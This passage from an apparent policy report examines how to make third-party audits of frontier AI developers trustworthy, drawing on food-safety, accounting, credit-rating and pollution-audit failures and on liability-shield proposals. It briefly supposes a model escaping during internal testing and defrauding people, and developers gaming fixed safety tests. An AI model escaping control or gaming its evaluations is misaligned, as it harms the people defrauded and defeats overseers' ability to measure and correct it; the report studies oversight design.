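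The closest evidence comes from government inspections of restaurants. Powell and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee over seven years, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest. They also cite a ten-year study of American railways, in which high audit scores partly reflected better compliance with the law but did not necessarily mean better safety. Neither study covered private food audits, but both suggest that a checklist can measure how well a company follows rules without measuring how likely it is to hurt someone.

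Suppliers' control over auditors' income makes matters worse. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, argue that auditors want contracts from suppliers who want the cheapest certificate they can get. Some auditors therefore inspect less thoroughly and skew their judgments of risk in the supplier's favour. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Challenges to Third Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* (2013) calls the resulting competition among auditors a "race to the bottom". Hatfield first audited PCA in 2007, after asking the plant's managers for their business. Munyon saw no ethical problem, because AIB's auditors earned salaries rather than commissions, but AIB itself depended on audits for nearly half its income. Experiments that change how auditors are paid can test how much such arrangements bias them.

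The best example of an audit that worked also involves PCA. In 2002 Nestlé sent its own auditors to PCA's Blakely plant, where they found rodent droppings, live insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella. They reached similar conclusions at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier. Representative Bart Stupak released these findings at a hearing in March 2009 and contrasted them with the work of the auditor that PCA paid (Stupak, in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*).

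The contrast is less clear-cut than Stupak suggested, because Nestlé's and AIB's visits were years apart. He also quoted a chummy email from Hatfield telling the plant's manager about an upcoming audit, and said that audit had produced a "superior" rating. AIB says the audit never took place, because PCA had gone out of business. Still, Nestlé's auditors had no reason to please PCA, and Nestlé was willing to reject a supplier over what they found.

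A company may also fail to fix the problems that auditors find. Auditors reported many faults at Nebraska Beef in the months before investigators linked the company to an *E. coli* outbreak in 2006. Federal officials later found that the company had not carried out the auditors' recommendations. Nebraska Beef denies causing the outbreak and says it had corrected the faults, but it could not provide documents to support this.

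### Adding tests to the audit

Some buyers supplement a supplier's audit with other checks. Costco and Kraft, for instance, carried out their own inspections and tested ingredients and plant surfaces for microbes. Audits, inspections and microbial tests each have different weaknesses.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled private audit | Dirty equipment, missing procedures | The supplier cleans up for the visit |
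| Supplier's laboratory certificate | A contaminated batch | The supplier forges it |
| Buyer's own audit | The same faults as a private audit, plus any the checklist omits | Small buyers can't afford it |
| Swabs of the plant | Bacteria living on equipment and floors | The auditor swabs the wrong places |
| Tests of the finished food | Contamination from any source | The sample misses the contaminated part |

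Several checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that the cereal and snack company Kellogg told Congress it had used private audits, suppliers' laboratory certificates, its own ingredient tests and its own assessments of risky ingredients. But PCA chose and paid the auditor and supplied the certificates, so a dishonest PCA could weaken two of these four checks at once.

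Kellogg and other buyers had also missed a warning in an earlier audit. Representative Henry Waxman told their executives that the audit showed PCA had no critical control points, the stages at which a plant controls hazards such as bacteria. Kellogg has since required its suppliers to take samples from their plants. After the Jensen outbreak, many large retailers began testing cantaloupes for listeria and salmonella.

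### The official programme for imported food

Congress created an official system of private certification in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. The FDA recognizes accreditation bodies, which approve certifiers, and the certifiers audit foreign farms and factories. Their auditors must notify the FDA immediately if they discover a serious risk to public health. Powell and colleagues note that ordinary private auditors have no duty to report even a supplier that fails outright. The food industry had strongly resisted an earlier FDA proposal for a certification programme that would alert the authorities to problems.

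The official certificates have only two uses, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification*. They help importers qualify for a scheme that speeds food through the border, and the FDA can require one before admitting a potentially harmful food. FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program* limits that requirement to "rare and specific circumstances". To use the faster route, importers must pay a fee, and every foreign supplier of the food must hold a valid certificate.

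The FDA publishes lists of the approved certifiers, but these do not show how much imported food the certifiers have checked. The share is probably small, because importers don't generally need a certificate and the main benefit of having one is faster entry. The programme would not have covered PCA or Jensen Farms, because both were American. It also shared some of private auditing's problems. In 2012 GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the FDA would have difficulty judging auditors' competence and avoiding conflicts of interest.

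### When one company's cheating hurts the rest

PCA supplied at most 2.5% of the market, but other companies had to recall more than 3,900 products that might have contained its peanuts. Food Safety News' *Meaningful Outbreak 5 PCA Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak* puts the losses at well over $1 billion. During the outbreak, CDC had to reassure the public that the major brands of jarred peanut butter were not part of the recall.

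The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 did more lasting damage. In September the public learned that Sanlu, one of the country's largest dairy companies, had sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, so suppliers could water down milk, add melamine and still pass the test. Six babies died and about 300,000 children fell ill. The government had earlier exempted Sanlu from routine quality inspections, a privilege meant for companies with good records.

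Government tests then found melamine in formula from 22 of 109 producers. The other 87 suffered too, because parents could not tell which formula was safe. For years afterwards, many parents who could afford foreign brands bought them instead. A trustworthy certificate would have helped careful Chinese producers, but Sanlu's exemption had given parents a reason to doubt official marks of quality.

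### What AI buyers might ask for

Large customers could create a market for AI audits, as supermarkets did for food audits. Governments, for example, could require audits in their procurement rules. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains. Food companies buy far more audits, but Jensen Farms' two "superior" ratings show that this does not guarantee rigour. Brundage and colleagues also warn that frontier AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

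Suppose a bank requires a safety certificate before it will buy Larkfield's model. If the bank's staff only need a document for their files, a lenient audit will do as well as a strict one, and Larkfield will prefer the lenient one. Food companies had a stronger reason than the bank to read their suppliers' audits, because a contaminated ingredient could force them into an expensive recall. Much of the harm from Larkfield's model might fall on people other than the bank.

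An auditor could repeat Hatfield's mistake by confirming that Larkfield tests its models for dangerous abilities but not reading the results. To avoid this, the auditor should see every result, including those from before a successful retest. Like the Jensen auditor, an auditor might also note that Larkfield had switched off a misuse filter for business customers, yet deduct no points because no law required the filter. The bank would then see only a score of 96% unless somebody there read the notes. Fixed tests could fail as the nitrogen test for milk did, if developers learned to raise their models' scores without making the models safer.

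A government or a large technology company could follow Nestlé's example and send its own testers to Larkfield. Smaller customers could not, but they would benefit if the large ones shared their findings. Heather Isley, co-owner of a small grocery chain that had sold PCA's peanuts, similarly asked Congress in 2009 that any rule requiring companies to report contamination to the government include a way to warn businesses too small to audit their own suppliers.

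## Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

Peanut Corporation of America chose and paid the auditor who rated its plant "superior". Companies in many other industries also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. It saves governments money but lets a company drop an auditor it finds too strict. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India and from finance, where the model has contributed to some very expensive failures.

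### Why a paying client can get a kinder report

Suppose Larkfield's auditors find a security weakness so serious that the company should lose its certificate. They make a profit of $1 million a year from Larkfield and expect to lose the contract if they fail the company, so passing it is worth $5 million to them over five years. If the weakness later causes a disaster and someone traces it to the audit, they will lose other clients and may have to pay damages, at a total cost of $60 million. If the chance of this is 5%, passing Larkfield costs them $3 million on average, which is less than they gain. If the chance is 10%, it costs them $6 million, and they do better to fail Larkfield.

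Reputation and liability keep auditors honest only if misconduct is likely enough to be exposed and exposure would cost them enough money. An auditor with hundreds of clients has more to lose than one that depends on a single developer for its income. Auditors may also have ties to a company besides the fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess.

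A company can get a favorable report even when every auditor is honest, by hiring several and publishing only the report it likes best. This is called auditor shopping. Suppose the company's model has a serious flaw that a competent auditor would miss 20% of the time. If the company secretly hires five auditors, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The chance would be lower if the auditors used similar methods and so tended to make the same mistakes. Companies can also shop before an audit begins if they know which auditors are lenient, which gives auditors who want more business a reason to earn that reputation.

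### Enron and Wirecard

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in a web of partnerships. For 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to its methods, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

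Koivula and Tlaie conclude that "financial dependence undermines oversight". At Andersen, it was mainly the partners handling Enron's account who depended on Enron, since the $52 million was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. All of Andersen's partners shared its reputation, but much of the benefit of pleasing Enron went to a few of them in Houston.

In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The threat of ruin had not made its partners in Houston careful enough.

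Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm money that Wirecard claimed to hold at a bank in Singapore, and had not asked the bank itself.

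Wirecard also paid KPMG, another accounting firm, which helped expose it. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in 2019 to investigate allegations in the press, and KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify much of the company's business. KPMG had a specific question to answer, under intense public attention, and no annual audit contract with Wirecard to protect. A firm can therefore criticize a client that pays it, but EY had weaker reasons to do so.

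### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging issuers, the organizations that borrow by selling bonds. Issuers want high ratings, which let them borrow at lower interest rates.

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) have settled with the US government over inflated ratings of such securities. The fall in house prices also surprised many lenders who earned no rating fees, so the downgrades alone do not show how much of the error came from banks paying for the ratings.

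A change in who paid for bond ratings in the 1970s gives a cleaner test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years issuers paid one agency but not the other. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it can't explain why the gap closed.

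S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the fees influenced the ratings.

Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. A paying issuer may share confidential information with the agency, and some of it may be favorable. Similarly, an AI developer might open more of its records to an auditor it had hired itself. The two studies give different explanations for the rise in S&P's ratings, and both could be partly right.

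More competition may not make rating agencies less lenient. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. As its share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely.

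The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated higher. The ratio was 2.2 where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation, so they had less reason to protect it.

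Later evidence is mixed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and rating levels. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* links growth in Fitch's share to higher ratings from the other two agencies, but growth in the share of a fourth agency, DBRS, to lower ones. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition among AI auditors might therefore do little harm under a watchful regulator, but nothing in this evidence suggests that competition alone would make them stricter.

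### Inspectors for the auditors

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but managers no longer choose who checks their accounts. A committee of independent directors must hire and oversee the auditors instead. The act also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to hand over to another after five years. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to have to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt this.

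The act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets auditing standards and inspects auditors. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select audits, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff who did the work. The board publishes the faults they find without naming the client. Criticisms of a firm's general quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies.

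Public companies and securities brokers must pay a fee that funds the board, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its business to a more lenient inspector.

Two studies suggest that inspections improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors who could face an inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. These measures are indirect, since an auditor worried about inspectors might also issue needless warnings, but the two studies used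 different methods and their results agree.

The board has lost funding and some of its independence since 2025. The SEC appoints and removes its members and approves its standards and budgets, as Ho explains in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. SEC chairman Paul Atkins forced out the board's previous head and appointed four new members in January 2026. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, knows the work well but now oversees his former firm. He is a retired partner of EY, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB requests feedback on 5-year strategic plan amid leadership changes*.

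The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* says the cuts included $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement. The compulsory fee fell by 18.4%, according to CFO Dive. In November the board approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

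In June the board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new strategy focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That could save effort on trivial cases, but it could also let careless audits go unpunished until investors lose money.

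It is too early to say whether audits will get worse. The board says it will use better technology to find problems sooner. Its penalties fell by half in 2025, but the total, $17.6 million, was still above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The changes do show how quickly a government can weaken an inspector that the audited industry cannot dismiss.

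### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues ran a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some companies chose their auditors and a lottery assigned auditors to the rest. Finance has no such trial. A court in Gujarat had ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under this system, each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in its air and water, and reported to the state regulator.

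Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half kept the existing system, and the researchers changed four things for the others.

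| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid an average of 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year, depending on accuracy |

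To compare the two groups, engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the existing system near the end of the trial. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of readings above it. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Real pollution does not cluster so closely below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

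Across all pollutants, auditors under the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this share by 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the reformed group cannot explain the change. These auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, although some psychologists have suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

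Factories also polluted less under the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

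The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. More honest audit reports might not have reduced pollution if nobody had acted on them.

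The trial does not show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms support one another. An auditor who gets a fixed fee from a central pool but faces no re-checks could skip the inspection and keep the fee, or take a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks.

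Two competent auditors may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, whereas two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney. There are also only a few frontier AI developers and not many people who can audit them, while Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms.

### Six arrangements for AI auditors

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
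|---|---|---|
| Company choice with disclosure | The developer | The developer |
| Public assignment | A public body | Taxpayers, developers or both |
| Levy | An independent fund | Developers, through the fund |
| Licensed competing regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
| Payment for detected violations | The developer, from a licensed list | The government, for each violation |
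| Insurers as principals | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums |

**Company choice with disclosure** would be the easiest option to introduce. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. Disclosure is useful even for organizations that do not sell audits. AVERI, the non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, lists charitable foundations and an AI insurance company among its funders. It has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from their executives, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

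Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Enron told its shareholders what it paid Andersen, but the disclosure did not improve the audit. An evaluator who takes no money still depends on the developer's goodwill for access to models, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer may respond to a harsh report by giving the evaluator less access next time, or none. Laws that guarantee access would reduce this dependence, whoever pays the evaluator.

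**Assignment by a public body.** Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body could appoint private auditors from a pool according to their expertise and pay them from both the public budget and industry fees. Larkfield could no longer choose its auditor or dismiss one over a bad report. This arrangement has the strongest supporting evidence because it is closest to the Gujarat experiment.

The scarcity of qualified auditors is the main obstacle. If only three teams could audit a frontier developer and two had recently worked for Larkfield, only one independent team would be left. In Gujarat, by contrast, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, found far too few qualified AI auditors to meet demand. They also warned that organizations competing to train and certify auditors might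 lower their standards to do it faster and more cheaply. A government rushing to fill its pool of auditors would add to that temptation.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy on developers, paid into a common fund run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period.

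They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could start the fund with its members' money. But a contributor that dislikes the reports could stop paying, so developers would jointly hold the power that each of them has now. A law could make the levy compulsory, but the officials who set a compulsory fee can also cut it, as the PCAOB's recent budgets show.

**Licensed competing regulators.** In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of that year's paper on cooperation in AI development, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could gain powers to demand audits, impose fines or revoke a developer's permission to operate. The regulators would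 compete to find better and cheaper methods, which might keep pace with AI more easily than government rules could. The proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are a version of this idea.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would still choose and pay their regulators. Competition could then reward lenient regulators as well as inventive ones, as it may have done among credit-rating agencies. A government could revoke lenient regulators' licences, but to identify them it would need some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

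**Payment for detected violations.** *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues against trying to make regulators strict by paying them for each violation they catch. It uses a model in which AI companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how careful to be.

A regulator that is paid for catching violations earns less the better it deters them. Suppose good testing costs the regulator an extra $1 million per company and has a 60% chance of catching a careless one, and the government pays the regulator $5 million for each one it catches. If companies are careless, good testing earns the regulator an average of $2 million per company. But companies that see good testing become careful, so the regulator catches none and loses $1 million per company. It then cuts back its testing, and the companies become careless again.

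Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is $2 million per company. A regulator whose good testing keeps companies careful makes $1 million after the cost of testing. One that skips the testing keeps the full $2 million if nobody discovers what it missed. Skipping therefore earns an average of $0.6 million if the government discovers 70% of such failures, which is less than good testing earns, but $1.4 million if it discovers only 30%.

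The scheme therefore works only if the government can discover what its regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need strong monitoring. In their model, generous payments may also lead regulators to slow companies down even when the risk is low.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Because the insurer would have to pay for a disaster, relying on a lenient audit could cost it money, so it has a reason to choose a good auditor and read the report. It may care more about safety than its client does. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours' houses as well as the owner's. The owner gains only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gains much more.

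However, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose a $5 million audit would lower the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. The audit would save society $100 million in expected losses, but if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, it would save the insurer only $2 million. The insurer would not buy the audit unless it was liable for at least $2.5 billion.

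Insurers also lack the records of past AI losses they need to set prices, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which recommends a national database of AI incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that several insurers, including AIG, have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes made by AI. Those that stay in the market might accept a box-ticking audit or charge too little to win customers. Unless the law forbade it, a developer could also set up its own insurance company, which would bring back the original conflict of interest.

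Nor does an insurer's money guarantee a good audit. AIG paid for one of the audits in which Peanut Corporation of America scored well.

### Re-checking AI audits

Each of these arrangements would work better if someone checked the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A legislature could protect such a body from the pressures the PCAOB now faces by fixing its funding for several years and making its members harder to dismiss.

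The body could borrow Gujarat's re-checks, but it would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits. If five frontier developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of audits would mean repeating one, and a lenient auditor would have an 80% chance of not being re-checked. If inspectors instead repeated 20 of the 100 tests in an audit at random, and the auditor had falsified 10 of the results, they would have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests.

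Inspectors would need to keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, because Larkfield might have changed it since. Even then, some results would differ by chance, so they would have to look for a pattern of errors in Larkfield's favour. They could not repeat an interview with an employee who had left, or easily overrule a judgment about whether managers took safety seriously. For those parts of the audit, they could only read the auditor's notes, as the PCAOB's inspectors do.

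## Rewards for passing and penalties for false claims

Re-checks can make a certificate more trustworthy, but where no law requires an audit, Larkfield still needs a reason to seek one. Courts, insurers and customers could provide that reason by treating certified developers better than others. Under consumer protection law, a developer that misleads people about its safety work may also have to answer to a regulator.

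### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital might sue Larkfield for negligence, arguing that a careful developer would have blocked the criminal's requests. This is a claim in tort, the branch of law that lets victims seek compensation for wrongful harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could earn protection from such claims. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models.

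The protection would not cover Larkfield's own use of its models. If a model escaped during an internal test and defrauded people, the victims could still sue Larkfield. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stopped meeting the standard.

Ball compares AI to other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and an electricity company is liable for a fire caused by a badly maintained power line but not for a customer's misuse of electricity. AI has so many uses that almost any misuse might count as foreseeable. Judges and juries without technical expertise could end up writing the industry's first safety standards, and one bad ruling might set American developers back by months. One weakness of the comparison is that Larkfield can inspect requests and refuse dangerous ones, while an electricity company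 can't tell what its customers are doing.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all of its clients. Larkfield would then have a reason to avoid a certifier whose other clients might cause a disaster. But if most frontier developers used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits.

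### Whether a shield makes developers less careful

One objection is that a company takes less care when nobody can sue it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) raised this objection to a bill that would have created a similar immunity from lawsuits, and added that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Supporters can reply that certification replaces the threat of a lawsuit with a stricter duty that applies before anyone gets hurt.

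Which side is right depends on how well lawsuits work now. Suppose a misuse filter would cost Larkfield $10 million a year and prevent $30 million of harm. If courts would make Larkfield pay for half of that harm, the filter saves the company $15 million, so Larkfield buys it. With a liability shield, the filter saves Larkfield nothing, so the company buys it only if the certifier requires it.

Now suppose that most victims never trace the harm to Larkfield's model, so Larkfield would pay for only a fifth of the harm. The filter would then save Larkfield only $6 million, so the company wouldn't use it. In that case, a certifier that required the filter would protect the public better than lawsuits do.

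A shield therefore works best when the certifier knows which precautions matter. If Larkfield's engineers discover a danger that the standard does not cover, fear of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to act before anyone updates the standard. A shield mostly removes that reason, unless ignoring the danger would count as gross negligence.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full shield could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care and let the victims try to prove otherwise. This would keep some pressure on developers to prevent the largest disasters, although developers are least likely to be able to pay for those.

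Victims would still need compensation. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who might otherwise have sued, and Ball's outline includes no such fund. The hospital could sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find.

### How California's shield disappeared

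California's SB 813 initially offered developers more protection than Ball proposed. The March 2025 version would have given them a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered the model's own failures as well as misuse, and reckless developers could have used it.

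Under the bill, the state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers but could not have changed their plans. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and a group representing lawyers who sue companies.

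By May, the bill offered only a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee warned that the bill could create costs for the state's justice department and courts. The committee held the bill back later that month, and the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) does not include a reason.

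Legislators revived the bill in January 2026. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyzed a version that no longer included the shield and would have set up a state commission to write safety standards. The governor signed a further revision on September 9. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to separate California rules when national and international standards were still developing.

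The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If the hospital sues Larkfield over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so Larkfield can show the court its audit and still lose.

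### What verification does in a Connecticut court

Connecticut enacted its own voluntary scheme in June 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. An April analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the rules in an earlier bill, and a later analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls the provisions that replaced them "substantially similar".

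Under those rules, each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how to measure that level. An approved IVO then signs an agreement with the state on which harms its verification covers.

A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the agreed scope. If an IVO had verified Larkfield's safeguards against cyberattacks, Larkfield could cite that verification in the hospital's lawsuit over the break-in, but not in a patient's lawsuit over bad medical advice from the model.

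Larkfield would also lose the right to use this evidence if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The evidence is never admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

Both states' rewards may be worth little. American courts often let defendants in negligence cases show that they followed industry standards, so Larkfield might have been able to present a good audit even without them.

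CSIS describes a much stronger proposal in Ohio, where a bill was still in committee in August. Under the bill, courts would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the risks the independent verification organization (IVO) had checked.

| Proposal or law | Effect of a certificate in a lawsuit | When the developer loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's full shield | Blocks tort claims over misuse by others | It was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
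| California, March 2025 draft | Complete defence to injury and property claims | It intended the misconduct |
| California, May 2025 draft | Court presumes reasonable care | The victim proves carelessness |
| California, final law | Evidence for the court to weigh | No automatic exceptions |
| Connecticut pilot | Evidence in some private lawsuits | It was reckless, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction |
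| Ohio bill | Court presumes no liability for verified risks | Strong evidence shows intentional misconduct, deception or concealment |

### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that test it

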